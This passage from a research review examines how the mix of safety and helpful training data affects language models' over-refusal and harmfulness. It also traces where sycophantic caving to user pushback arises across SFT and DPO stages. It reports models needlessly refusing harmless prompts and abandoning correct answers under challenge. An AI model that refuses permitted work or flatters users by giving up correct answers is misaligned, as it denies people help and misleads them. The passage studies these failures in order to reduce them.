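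For each model, the researchers selected the run with the lowest B among those with an H of at least 90, a rule that favors lucky runs. They repeated the selected configurations with three random seeds. The standard deviations were at most 0.57 points for B and 1.10 for H, although Fanar reached the target in only two of its three runs. Seeds alone therefore probably don't explain ALLaM's spread. Seeds mattered more in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026), where models fine-tuned on harmless data with three different seeds differed in harmful compliance by a median of 5 points and as much as 26.

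Other studies controlled the mix more tightly. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) kept the model and training settings fixed while combining three amounts of safety data with five amounts of data against over-refusal. The best balance came from 1,200 examples of each, but adding examples also enlarged the dataset. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) reports a scan on a small Brazilian-Portuguese model that varied only the share of general data, from 10% to 60%. In that model's main training, restoring the share of general data removed most needless refusals. The model still refused some people who wanted to help a friend in crisis until its developers added more examples of helpful responses, including extra copies of the crisis cases.

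The ratio also cannot make up for poor data. *DataRx* (2026) mixed safety examples into fine-tuning on mathematics. Raising the share of examples from the BeaverTails dataset made models less safe. A few examples from another dataset, Aegis, greatly improved safety, but adding more sometimes reversed part of the gain.

The form of the refusals can matter as much as their number. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on safety responses that contained either only a statement of refusal or only the reasons for refusing. As the number of safety examples rose from 256 to 1,024, compliance with harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts fell from 46% to 25% with statements, but stayed at 65% to 71% with reasons. Compliance with harmful prompts never exceeded 6%. *Think Before Refusal* (2025) varied the share of safety examples that include a reflection on the request, raising it from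 0 to 100% in steps of ten points. Needless refusals by Llama-2-7B fell steadily as the share rose, without a loss of safety.

### Two DPO datasets with different rejected answers

Zbib and colleagues followed SFT with DPO on two datasets, each with 10,000 benign pairs and 10,000 harmful ones. In the harmful pairs, the chosen response is a refusal and the rejected one is a harmful completion. In the benign pairs, the chosen response is a helpful answer, and the rejected one is a weaker helpful answer in the first dataset (V1) and a refusal in the second (V2). V2 produced the DPO results given earlier for Qwen 7B and Llama. Comparing the two datasets is close to an ideal test of the mix of rejected responses, because they differ only in the benign pairs' rejected responses, which are half of the total.

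In the worked model, V1 should make a language model more likely to refuse, because refusals appear only as chosen responses. V2 should cancel much of that effect. The table shows the four models with measured results for both datasets. Each row uses the same file order for V1 and V2.

| Model | B/H after SFT | After V1 | After V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM | 16.5/92.3 | 17.3/88.0 | 16.3/88.1 |
| Llama | 22.0/92.8 | 28.3/94.5 | 31.3/96.2 |
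| Qwen 3B | 22.6/92.8 | 17.8/85.7 | 17.9/86.1 |
| Qwen 7B | 18.6/92.4 | 14.8/90.5 | 13.7/89.5 |

The two datasets had nearly the same effect. Replacing 10,000 weaker answers with refusals changed B by about a point or less in three models. In Llama, B was three points higher after V2, although V2 is the dataset that penalizes needless refusals. The results depended far more on the model than on the rejected responses. Both datasets made Llama refuse more and the two Qwen models refuse less. In ALLaM, H fell by about four points and B hardly changed.

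V1 also lowered both refusal rates in the Qwen models, even though none of its pairs ranked an answer above a refusal. Displacement could explain this, since Razin and colleagues also saw refusals fall after DPO on pairs that mostly favored refusals. V2 may have had a weak effect because the benign prompts came from a separate collection of Arabic preference data. If few of them resembled the sensitive test questions, learning not to refuse them would have changed little on the test.

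Some of the differences between V1 and V2 may be noise. With other file orders, ALLaM scored as low as 13.0/84.5 under V1, and one V1 run left Llama at 74.8/89.3, far worse on harmless prompts than its other runs. The V2 runs for each model agreed within about a point. Fanar went from 14.0/90.0 to 30.1/97.2 under V1, but the researchers could not make a comparable V2 measurement and excluded their estimate from the comparisons.

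### How accurate the refusal labels are

An AI judge, Qwen3Guard, classified each response as a refusal or not. To check it, two people labeled 300 responses in a blinded audit. They agreed on 89.0% of them. After they settled their disagreements, Qwen3Guard matched their labels on 88.7% of the responses and a second AI judge, Aya Expanse 32B, matched on 91.0%, but this difference was not conclusive.

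On a balanced part of the audit sample, the judge's labels gave a lower B than the human labels (16.7 versus 23.3) and a higher H (82.0 versus 76.7). These differences are larger than most of the changes after DPO. Comparisons between runs can still be valid if the judge makes such errors equally often for every run. Its accuracy was 86.7% on responses from Qwen models and 90.0% on the others, but the sample was too small to establish or rule out a bias.

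### How Meta set the mix for Llama 3

Meta adjusted its safety data for Llama 3 by measuring two opposite failures. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports the violation rate, the share of responses that break a safety policy, and the false refusal rate, the share of harmless prompts that the model refuses. The training data combined ordinary helpful examples with adversarial prompts and borderline ones, which resemble adversarial prompts but should be answered. One borderline test prompt asks how to steal the spotlight from a best friend.

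Meta trained models on many mixes and plotted both rates for each. The 8-billion-parameter model needed a larger share of safety data than the 70-billion-parameter model to become comparably safe. The larger model also achieved a better balance, which Meta attributes to its greater ability to tell adversarial prompts from borderline ones. The worked model predicts the same pattern.

Meta experimented with the ratio of adversarial, borderline and helpful examples, and then used different safety mixes for different model sizes in DPO. It also found that DPO worked especially well when the two responses in a pair had nearly orthogonal embeddings, meaning that their numerical representations had little in common. Razin and colleagues similarly found that training only on the least similar pairs prevented a loss of refusals. Meta's account of its safety training gives no exact ratios and relies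 on internal benchmarks, so outsiders cannot check how much the tailored mixes helped.

### Refusal triggers

Three studies from 2026 focus on examples near the boundary between harmful and harmless requests. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) observe that harmful prompts contain harmless parts. For example, in a request for help making a fake testimonial video, asking for help and mentioning a video are both harmless. A model that learns to refuse the whole request may also learn to associate those parts with refusal.

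The researchers had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from each training prompt and keep the rest. For example, instructions for breaking into a filing cabinet and stealing documents became instructions for opening one legally. After SFT on refusals alone, a Llama 3 model refused all of these sanitized prompts. Giving harmless examples 80% of the weight in training reduced the refusal rate only to 71%.

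Xue and colleagues then used 248 sanitized prompts with helpful answers as the harmless half of the SFT data. They compared this with about 22,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. Both models were "uncensored" versions that rarely refused anything before this training. The table averages results over five sets of harmless prompts and three sets of harmful ones. An attack counts as successful if the response contains no refusal phrase.

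| Model and harmless data | Harmless prompts refused (%) | Successful attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, before training | 6.5 | 83.4 |
| Alpaca | 89.6 | 0.5 |
| Sanitized prompts | 28.5 | 4.4 |
| Qwen2.5, before training | 3.9 | 85.5 |
| Alpaca | 67.5 | 0.3 |
| Sanitized prompts | 28.5 | 3.2 |

The sanitized prompts led to far fewer needless refusals, but somewhat more attacks succeeded, so neither dataset is better on both measures. These results show several times as many refusals as before training, although Xue and colleagues write that their method brings refusals below that level.

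They also rewrote the sanitized prompts to be progressively less like the harmful originals. Refusals on one set of harmless prompts rose from 21.1% with the closest versions to 54.6% and then 60.3%. Successful attacks on one harmful set fell from 8.0% to 3.5%, then rose to 4.2%. The least similar version was worse than the intermediate one on both measures. This experiment is better evidence that closeness to the boundary matters than the comparison with Alpaca, which compared a few hundred examples with thousands.

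### Contrastive refinement

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, try to separate toxic prompts from harmless prompts that merely sound toxic before teaching any refusals. They argue that training on one prompt changes a model's response to another in proportion to the similarity of the two prompts' gradients. In their measurements, the two kinds of prompt remained highly similar throughout safety training. In the worked model, this corresponds to a small $a$, where training changes readiness much more than separation.

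Their method adds a short stage before SFT that uses 500 toxic prompts and 250 harmless prompts that sound toxic. This stage pushes the model's internal representations of the two groups apart in a middle layer and leaves the later layers unchanged. The usual SFT then uses 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 refusals of toxic prompts. One baseline omits the extra stage, and another adds the 250 harmless prompts to the SFT data instead.

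Those 250 prompts came from XSTest, a benchmark for over-refusal, so the table leaves out XSTest and averages results over four other sets of harmless prompts. Each cell gives the share of harmless prompts that the model refused, followed by the share of its responses to toxic prompts that were unsafe.

| Training (%) | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 22.5 / 28 | 28.0 / 5 | 18.3 / 7 |
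| SFT with the 250 prompts added | 22.5 / 23 | 22.5 / 5 | 18.3 / 9 |
| Contrastive stage, then SFT | 11.8 / 19 | 12.0 / 6 | 8.5 / 9 |

The contrastive stage roughly halved needless refusals and left safety about the same or better. Adding the same prompts to the SFT data had much less effect, perhaps because they made up only about 1% of that data. The extra stage also lowered Llama's accuracy from 56% to 51% on a set of difficult science questions and from 45% to 39% on another science test.

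The mix mattered here as well. The smallest model needlessly refused fewer prompts when trained with two or three toxic prompts for each harmless one than with ratios of 1:1 or 5:1. At both of those ratios, it refused about 16% of the harmless prompts. Lu and colleagues did not vary the number of refusals in the SFT stage.

### Boundary-aware self-distillation

In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) had the narrower goal of training Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation but still answer factual questions about the same political topics. The model itself wrote the training refusals after being instructed to refuse. On the first attempt, it failed to produce a usable refusal for 19.9% of the harmful prompts. Repeated attempts with stronger instructions reduced this to 0.2%, so the difficult prompts stayed in the data.

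Training on those refusals alone raised refusal of harmful political prompts from 9.5% to 84.8%. The effect also extended beyond politics. Unsafe responses on three general benchmarks fell from 26.3% to 0.1%, but refusals of XSTest's harmless prompts rose from 2% to 74%.

To correct this, López-Ávila and colleagues generated pairs of harmful and harmless prompts about the same subject. In one pair, about Australia's 2020 refugee policy, the harmless prompt asks what role the border force played, and the harmful one asks for an argument that its enforcement was malicious and deserves condemnation. These are pairs of prompts, unlike preference pairs, and the training uses no rejected responses. On harmless prompts, a penalty keeps the model's output probabilities close to those it had before training.

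In a matched comparison, adding about 5,000 harmless boundary prompts cut refusals on unseen pairs from 32.9% to 4.2% on the harmless side and from 91.9% to 87.7% on the harmful side. In a similar experiment with a DeepSeek reasoning model, refusals fell from 82.0% to 28.7% on the harmless side and from 85.3% to 81.0% on the harmful side.

These gains were local. The next table shows results averaged over two seeds at the end of longer training runs. "General" data is about 5,000 harmless prompts from a broader collection.

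| Rate (%) | Refusals only | With general data | With general and boundary data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless side of pairs refused | 63.6 | 31.0 | 1.8 |
| Harmful side of pairs refused | 95.6 | 89.8 | 87.4 |
| XSTest harmless prompts refused | 70.0 | 3.0 | 9.0 |
| Unsafe responses, general benchmarks | 0.2 | 20.6 | 19.0 |

General data almost eliminated needless refusals on XSTest but left the model refusing nearly a third of the harmless political prompts. It also erased most of the safety gain outside politics. Boundary data fixed the political refusals that remained with general data. The runs differ in other details, including who wrote the answers to the general prompts, so the XSTest difference between the last two columns may not come from the boundary data. In a closer comparison, adding boundary prompts left Qwen's refusal rate on XSTest at 13.2%.

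### Better examples or a better ratio

None of the three studies trained its baseline at a range of ratios, so none tested directly whether a well-chosen ratio could have done as well as its new method. The Arabic sweeps suggest a rough substitute for that test, because changing the ratio there left the log-odds gap between harmful and harmless prompts almost unchanged. If the same is true of each baseline here, we can use its gap to estimate the share of harmful prompts it would still have handled safely at a ratio that reduced its needless refusals to the new method's level.

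| Method and baseline | Harmless prompts refused (%) | Harmful prompts handled safely (%) | Expected from a new ratio (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanitized prompts instead of Alpaca, Llama 3 | 89.6 → 28.5 | 99.5 → 95.6 | 91 |
| Sanitized prompts instead of Alpaca, Qwen2.5 | 67.5 → 28.5 | 99.8 → 96.8 | 99 |
| Contrastive stage instead of added prompts, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 22.5 → 11.8 | 77 → 81 | 61 |
| Contrastive stage instead of added prompts, Qwen2.5-7B | 22.5 → 12.0 | 95 → 94 | 90 |
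| Contrastive stage instead of added prompts, Llama-3-8B | 18.3 → 8.5 | 91 → 91 | 81 |
| Boundary prompts added, Qwen3-8B | 32.9 → 4.2 | 91.9 → 87.7 | 50 |

By this estimate, boundary prompts did far better than changing the ratio could have, at least on political prompts built the same way as the training data. Contrastive refinement also beat the estimate in all three models, though the table doesn't include the loss in general knowledge that came with it. The evidence for sanitized prompts is weaker because they did better than estimated in Llama but worse in Qwen. The Qwen estimate also depends on the few attacks that succeeded after training with Alpaca.

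The estimate assumes that a new ratio shifts the log-odds equally for every prompt, which is less plausible for averages over very different test sets. Training each baseline at three or four ratios would replace the estimate with a measurement. The Arabic study may have found so little effect from rejecting needless refusals only because its harmless prompts were too easy. Repeating the comparison of V1 and V2 with harmless prompts near the boundary with harmful ones would test this.

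## What existing preference sets and published checkpoints show

The experiments so far mostly used data that researchers built to study particular failures. Developers build most preference data to make a model more useful in general, and the data's effect on any one failure is a by-product. One well-studied failure is sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. A few developers publish a copy of their model after each training stage, along with much of the training data, so outsiders can measure when sycophancy appears and look for its source.

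### Sycophancy at each stage

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three such models on three benchmarks. SycEval measures how often a model switches from a right answer to a wrong one when challenged. A benchmark by Perez and colleagues measures how often a model agrees with an opinion the user has stated, with 50% as the neutral point. ELEPHANT checks whether a model's advice validates the user's feelings, avoids direct guidance or accepts the user's framing of the problem.

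| Benchmark and model | Base (%) | After SFT (%) | After preference training (%) | Final (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval, SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval, OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval, Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions, SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinions, OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinions, Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
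| ELEPHANT, SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT, OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT, Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

The largest rises were on ELEPHANT, where all three models scored 27 to 35 points higher after SFT than their base models. SycEval scores, however, fell after SFT, and OLMo 3's biggest increase on opinions came from the reinforcement learning that followed DPO. Preference training raised only four of the nine scores, by an average of 4.2 points, and three of those increases were in OLMo 3. Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training is not the main cause of sycophancy.

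Some changes were larger than the averages show. ELEPHANT includes posts by people whom other readers had judged to be in the wrong. On these posts, DPO raised OLMo 3's rate of validating the author's feelings from 74.0% to 87.6% and its rate of avoiding direct guidance from 65.8% to 83.9%, but lowered its rate of accepting the author's framing from 87.7% to 70.5%. The ELEPHANT score in the table includes only the first of these three rates, so it doesn't show that one kind of sycophancy fell while the others rose.

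SycEval also measures how often a model accepts a correction when its first answer was wrong. On medical questions, DPO made OLMo 3 give up fewer right answers (82.2%, down from 86.7%) but also accept fewer corrections (77.0%, down from 85.3%). On mathematics, Tülu 3 improved on both measures, and it accepted 73.5% of corrections, up from 43.3%. These comparisons are rough because each checkpoint gets different questions right at first.

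### Learning the difference between two sources

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, by Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), reports a very different result for OLMo 3. They asked 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly, then challenged each answer with messages such as "Are you sure?". OLMo 3 gave up its right answer 12.5% of the time after SFT and 31.6% after DPO.

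The DPO data has about 260,000 pairs. In nearly half of them, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the chosen response and a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote the rejected one, following Geng and colleagues' recipe. For most of the rest, GPT-4.1 picked the better and worse responses from a pool of 23 models. Training on the Qwen3 pairs alone raised the rate to 38.1%, compared with 21.1% for the GPT-4.1-judged pairs.

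The preference labels themselves appear to discourage sycophancy. Only 11 pairs contain a factual correction by the user, and none of those shows a model giving in to the user. An AI judge found agreement with the user's stance in 5.9% of chosen responses and 6.4% of rejected ones. When only one response in a pair endorsed a false premise, that response was chosen just 10.6% of the time.

Blank and colleagues propose that the model learns how the two source models differ. This is plausible because the formula given earlier for the model that minimizes the DPO loss depends on $\pi_w/\pi_l$, the ratio of the chosen and rejected distributions. If one model writes all the chosen responses and another all the rejected ones, that ratio reflects every difference between them, including differences nobody intended to teach.

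To test this, they trained the SFT version of OLMo 3 on responses from 15 pairs of source models. The table shows four of these pairs, each in both directions. The last three columns show how often the model gave up right answers.

| Chosen source | Rejected source | Chosen source (%) | Rejected source (%) | Trained model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-0.6B | 13.6 | 0.6 | 38.1 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-32B | 0.6 | 13.6 | 0.6 |
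| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-1B | 44.9 | 24.2 | 22.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B | 24.2 | 44.9 | 5.1 |
| OLMo-2-7B | OLMo-2-32B | 46.4 | 27.1 | 17.9 |
| OLMo-2-32B | OLMo-2-7B | 27.1 | 46.4 | 11.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-4B | 5.3 | 6.7 | 24.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-14B | 6.7 | 5.3 | 6.6 |

The logarithm of the ratio between the two sources' rates predicted the trained model's rate well, with an $R^2$ of 0.76. But larger models are often more sycophantic, so size could be responsible instead. The OLMo-2 pair helps separate the two explanations, because the smaller model caves more and preferring the smaller model's responses led to more caving. In the last pair, Qwen3-14B caves slightly less than Qwen3-4B, yet preferring Qwen3-14B's responses nearly doubled the trained model's rate. Something else that comes with size probably matters too.

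The formula also does not explain why the difference carries over to pushback, because it applies to each prompt separately and almost none of the training prompts contain pushback. The test starts only from right answers, so unlike the balanced-training experiments, it cannot show whether the model also corrects more of its mistakes.

The effect also occurs with other training methods. Models trained with six other preference losses had rates of 32.4% to 44.5%, although some of them often gave no readable answer after the challenge. SFT on the chosen responses alone produced a rate of 21.3%, an increase nearly half as large as DPO's, so some of the effect occurs without training on rejected responses.

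### Why removing pairs hardly helps

The sycophancy does not seem to come from a few bad pairs that could simply be removed. Blank and colleagues measured how each pair's two responses differed in the model's internal activity, then scored the pair by how closely that difference matched the change DPO had caused. In earlier work, removing the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs had eliminated 63% of another unwanted behavior, but removing 60,000 did not reduce sycophancy. A second method was meant to find the pairs that encourage sycophancy most, but with OLMo 3's own training settings, its top 25,000 pairs had no more effect than 25,000 random ones.

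*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) reports a similar failure on the same data. AI judges and several refined probes found little sign of sycophancy, and removing 30,000 pairs reduced the behavior only slightly.

The likely reason is that every pair written by the same two models reflects a little of the difference between those models. If so, filtering has the same effect as training on a smaller dataset, and sycophancy falls slowly as the dataset shrinks. Training on a random 100,000 of the single-source pairs gave a sycophancy rate of 33.0%, and training on 75,000 gave 31.1%. These random samples don't rule out a small set of harmful pairs, since a sample of three quarters of the data would keep about three quarters of that set. The stronger evidence against such a set is that both search methods failed here after working on other problems.

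Changing the sources works better than filtering, but it can lower accuracy. Reversing the chosen and rejected labels on the Qwen pairs nearly eliminated caving, but accuracy on the full set of multiple-choice questions was 39.3%, compared with 57.7% with the original labels. Part of that drop came from long answers that were cut off before the model gave a choice.

This limits what a description of the rejected mix can reveal. Someone might correctly label each of the small Qwen model's responses as inaccurate or incomplete, but those labels wouldn't show how the two source models respond to pushback, and training on the pairs changed how the trained model responds to it. Developers therefore need to record which models wrote each side of the data and test for failures that the labels don't cover.

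### Why the two studies disagree

Both studies tested the same OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 checkpoints, so different models cannot explain the disagreement. In both, DPO made Tülu 3 somewhat less likely to cave. The results differ for OLMo 3, whose caving rate rose by 3.3 points in one study and 19.1 in the other.

Much of the answer lies in how the user objects. Yang and colleagues' objections always name a wrong answer, sometimes with an invented citation, while those in Blank and colleagues' main test don't name one. When Blank and colleagues added challenges that named a wrong answer, OLMo 3 caved 97.5% of the time after SFT and 96.7% after DPO, so DPO had almost no room to make it worse. By that measure, all of the sycophancy was present after SFT, but on challenges without a named answer, the SFT model caved only 40% as often as the DPO model.

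This ceiling is only part of the explanation, since OLMo 3's SycEval score after SFT was 60.5%. In addition, half of the SycEval tests state the wrong answer before the question, so in those tests the model never has to abandon an answer it has given. The baselines also differ. Yang and colleagues start from the base model and ask how much of the final sycophancy exists before preference training, while Blank and colleagues start from the SFT checkpoint and ask what DPO adds.

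Yang and colleagues also argue from the training data. They found a direction in each model's internal activity that is associated with sycophancy and scored the data along it. SFT and preference data had similar average scores, but OLMo 3 saw 17 times as many SFT examples. This comparison is weak evidence about DPO, which learns from the difference between chosen and rejected responses rather than their average. Chosen responses did score slightly higher than rejected ones in all three model families. The direction may also be a poor measure of sycophancy. OLMo 3's highest-scoring dataset consists of math word problems, and strengthening the direction barely changed the sycophancy of that model's written responses.

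The wording of the challenge also matters in Blank and colleagues' own experiments, where the same training made Tülu 3 more sycophantic on one test and less on another. They retrained Tülu 3 from its SFT checkpoint, using new responses that Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B wrote to its original DPO prompts. Caving to unspecific challenges rose from 11.4% to 27.0%, while caving to challenges that named a wrong answer fell from 71.4% to 59.7%. The two Qwen models differ in the same way, with Qwen3-32B caving more than Qwen3-0.6B to unspecific challenges but slightly less to those that name a wrong answer.

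### Deference and caving have different origins

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, give a broader reason why such studies disagree. They tested 13 checkpoints from five model lineages and separated a model's lead from a suggestion's push. The lead is how firmly the model holds its answer, measured as the log-probability of that answer minus that of the suggested one. The push is how much the suggestion shrinks the lead. A model adopts the suggestion only if the push is at least as large as the lead. If a suggestion has a push of 2, a model with a lead of 1 will switch and a model with a lead of 4 will not, although the suggestion influenced both equally.

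Post-training increased the lead by a factor of two to twenty without a matching gain in accuracy. Trained models therefore changed their answers less often when a claim appeared alongside the question, although the claim influenced them no less. Every base model already deferred to such claims and gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger known to be unreliable. The larger leads also make wrong answers harder to correct, so part of the apparent drop in sycophancy may be stubbornness.

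Caving in conversation followed a different pattern. When a user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models mostly kept their answers. Every later checkpoint gave up correct answers more often than its base model, even when the answers were held equally firmly. In Tülu 3, caving was most common after SFT, and DPO then reduced it, as in the other two studies. In OLMo 2, it increased at every stage. When the user named an alternative, most of the trained models gave up firmly held answers almost as readily as loosely held ones.

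### What human labels reward

OLMo 3's preference labels came from models, but researchers have long suspected that human labels favor flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) tested this in three datasets of human choices. An AI grader rated how far each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The table shows how often the preferred response agreed with the user more than the other response did, minus how often it agreed less, in percentage points.

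| Type of claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is modest, and much of it is appropriate, since people should prefer a response that confirms a true statement. Chatbot Arena is a clear exception because its users favored agreement most strongly when the moral claim was invalid, which is where agreement does the most harm. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the differences partly reflect who gave the ratings and what they were asked to judge.

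Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained no models on these datasets, and the OLMo 3 results show why auditing labels cannot replace training. The OLMo 3 labels mostly favored correcting false premises, yet caving still increased. An audit can also miss the opposite risk, which Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise. A dataset full of valid claims may reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a model that agreement is good in general.

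A separate experiment used reinforcement learning to train a small Llama model with judges whose instructions emphasized values such as supportiveness. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9%, compared with 36.9% when the instructions favored the opposite values. The 20 values were chosen because judges applying them tended to favor sycophantic responses, so the result shows that such instructions can increase sycophancy, but not how often they do.

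### What comparing stages cannot separate

SFT and DPO differ in their prompts, responses, loss and amount of data, so a change between two checkpoints cannot be attributed to any one of these. The comparison also depends on the order of the two stages. OLMo 3 already caved to nearly every named wrong answer after SFT, so DPO could hardly have raised that rate, whatever its data contained. If DPO had come first, the high rate might have been attributed to DPO instead.

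The training stages are also not fully separate. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that preference-trained models wrote much of the SFT data, so sycophancy that a model picks up during SFT may have begun in another model's preference training.

The retraining experiments by Blank and colleagues avoid some of these problems. When they ran DPO from the same Tülu 3 checkpoint with the same prompts, caving to unspecific challenges fell to 7.0% with the original responses and rose to 27.0% with the Qwen responses. That difference must come from the responses and how they were paired, so DPO has no fixed effect on sycophancy. Their comparison of DPO with SFT on the chosen responses is less controlled, because the SFT run used a learning rate five times as high.

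## Separating better discrimination from a changed readiness to act

On medical questions, DPO made OLMo 3 give up fewer right answers when challenged, but also accept fewer corrections. The model may have become worse at telling good objections from bad ones, or it may have become less willing to change its answer. Earlier sections compared log-odds to separate these possibilities. Psychologists use a closely related and much better studied method called signal detection theory. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) explain it in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, with applications from lie detection to jury decisions.

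### Two distributions and a threshold

Suppose a model gives each prompt a single score for the strength of the evidence that it is harmful, and refuses whenever the score exceeds a threshold. Harmful prompts score higher on average, but some harmless questions about weapons score higher than some politely worded harmful requests. The theory assumes that the scores for harmful and harmless prompts are each normally distributed, with the same spread. Because the two distributions overlap, every threshold produces some errors.

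Refusing a harmful prompt is a hit, and refusing a harmless one is a false alarm, so H is the hit rate and B is the false-alarm rate. In Stanislaw and Todorov's example, adapted to refusals, harmless prompts have an average score of 0 and harmful ones an average of 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. If the model refuses prompts that score above a threshold of 0.5, it refuses 93.3% of harmful prompts and 30.9% of harmless ones.

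The calculation also works backwards, from the two rates to the distributions. Let $z(p)$ be the value below which a share $p$ of a standard normal distribution lies, so that $z(0.5)=0$, $z(0.933)=1.5$ and $z(0.309)=-0.5$. Then:

$$d'=z(H)-z(B),\qquad c=-\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H)+z(B)]$$

Sensitivity, $d'$, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. In the example, it is 2. The criterion, $c$, is how far the threshold is above the midpoint between the averages. Here it is −0.5, because the threshold is 0.5 and the midpoint is 1. A model with a lower $c$ refuses more readily.

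Moving the threshold changes both rates but leaves $d'$ alone. A single $d'$ therefore describes a whole curve of operating points, $H=\Phi(d'+z(B))$, where $\Phi$ reverses $z$ and turns a score back into a share. These are some of the points for $d'=2$:

| $c$ | B (%) | H (%) |
|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 50.0 | 97.7 |
| −0.5 | 30.9 | 93.3 |
| 0 | 15.9 | 84.1 |
| 0.5 | 6.7 | 69.1 |
| 1.0 | 2.3 | 50.0 |

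An update moved the invented model Birch from B = 12 and H = 88 to B = 20 and H = 94. Its $d'$ rose from 2.35 to 2.40, and Birch's original curve passes through H = 93.4 at B = 20. If the theory's assumptions hold, nearly all of the change came from a greater readiness to refuse.

Here, accepting a correction counts as a hit and giving up a right answer counts as a false alarm. DPO moved OLMo 3's $d'$ from −0.06 to −0.18 and its $c$ from −1.08 to −0.83. The model barely distinguished good objections from bad ones at either stage, and DPO mainly made it switch answers less often.

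### Where the threshold should be

A criterion of zero is not a general ideal. Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, derives the threshold that gives the best average outcome. For refusals, it is:

$$c_{\text{best}}=\frac{1}{d'}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{\text{share of harmless prompts}}{\text{share of harmful prompts}}\times\frac{\text{cost of a needless refusal}}{\text{cost of a missed refusal}}\right)$$

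Suppose a model has a $d'$ of 2.35 and one missed refusal is as bad as 15 needless ones. On the Arabic test set, which has about nine harmless prompts for each harmful one, the best criterion is −0.24, and the model should refuse 92% of harmful prompts and 17% of harmless ones. In a service where one prompt in a thousand is harmful, the best criterion is 1.79, and the model should refuse only 27% of harmful prompts and 0.15% of harmless ones. If a missed refusal in that service is instead a thousand times as bad as a needless one, the best criterion falls to about zero.

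Landy describes the same conflict for airport baggage screeners. Bombs are very rare, which favors a high threshold, but missing one would be a disaster, which favors a low threshold. Two developers can therefore want different values of $c$ from the same model, while both should want a higher $d'$.

### The Arabic models on this scale

Zbib and colleagues published refusal rates but not $d'$ or $c$, so the table below gives values calculated from their rates using the formulas. In the table, "DPO" means training on V2, the dataset whose benign pairs have needless refusals as the rejected responses.

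| Model | $d'$ before training | $d'$ after SFT | $d'$ after DPO | $c$ before training | $c$ after SFT | $c$ after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM | 1.95 | 2.40 | 2.16 | −0.11 | −0.23 | −0.10 |
| Llama | 2.08 | 2.23 | 2.26 | +0.21 | −0.34 | −0.64 |
| Qwen 3B | 1.87 | 2.21 | 2.00 | +0.38 | −0.35 | −0.08 |
| Qwen 7B | 1.91 | 2.33 | 2.35 | +0.43 | −0.27 | −0.08 |

SFT improved discrimination in all four models and also made them more ready to refuse. For Qwen 7B, $d'$ rose from 1.91 to 2.33, which means a randomly drawn harmful prompt would have a higher score than a randomly drawn harmless one about 95% of the time, up from about 91%.

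DPO mostly moved Qwen 7B and Llama along their SFT curves, in opposite directions. If DPO had only made Qwen 7B refuse less readily, its SFT curve would have given H = 89.1 at its new B, close to the 89.5 it reached. DPO moved ALLaM and Qwen 3B inward from their curves, leaving both about four percentage points below the H those curves predict at their new B.

The sampling error in these changes in $d'$ is about 0.07 if the responses before and after DPO are independent. The gains of 0.02 and 0.03 in Qwen 7B and Llama are therefore indistinguishable from zero, while the losses of 0.24 in ALLaM and 0.21 in Qwen 3B are about three times the error.

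The comparison is biased against DPO, however, because Zbib and colleagues picked each SFT run as the best of several. For all four models, the selected run had the highest $d'$ of the four runs with 95% helpful answers. The averages of those four runs were 2.33 for ALLaM, 2.15 for Llama, 2.18 for Qwen 3B and 2.29 for Qwen 7B. Relative to these averages, DPO lowered $d'$ by 0.17 for both ALLaM and Qwen 3B, and raised it by 0.11 for Llama and 0.06 for Qwen 7B. Using the averages probably overcorrects, since DPO started from the selected run and would have inherited any real advantage it had. ALLaM and Qwen 3B show losses either way, but these are probably smaller than the losses in the table.

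The same calculation clarifies the collapse into blanket refusal. These are the results for Qwen 7B when Zbib and colleagues trained it on refusals alone:

| Training step | B (%) | H (%) | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
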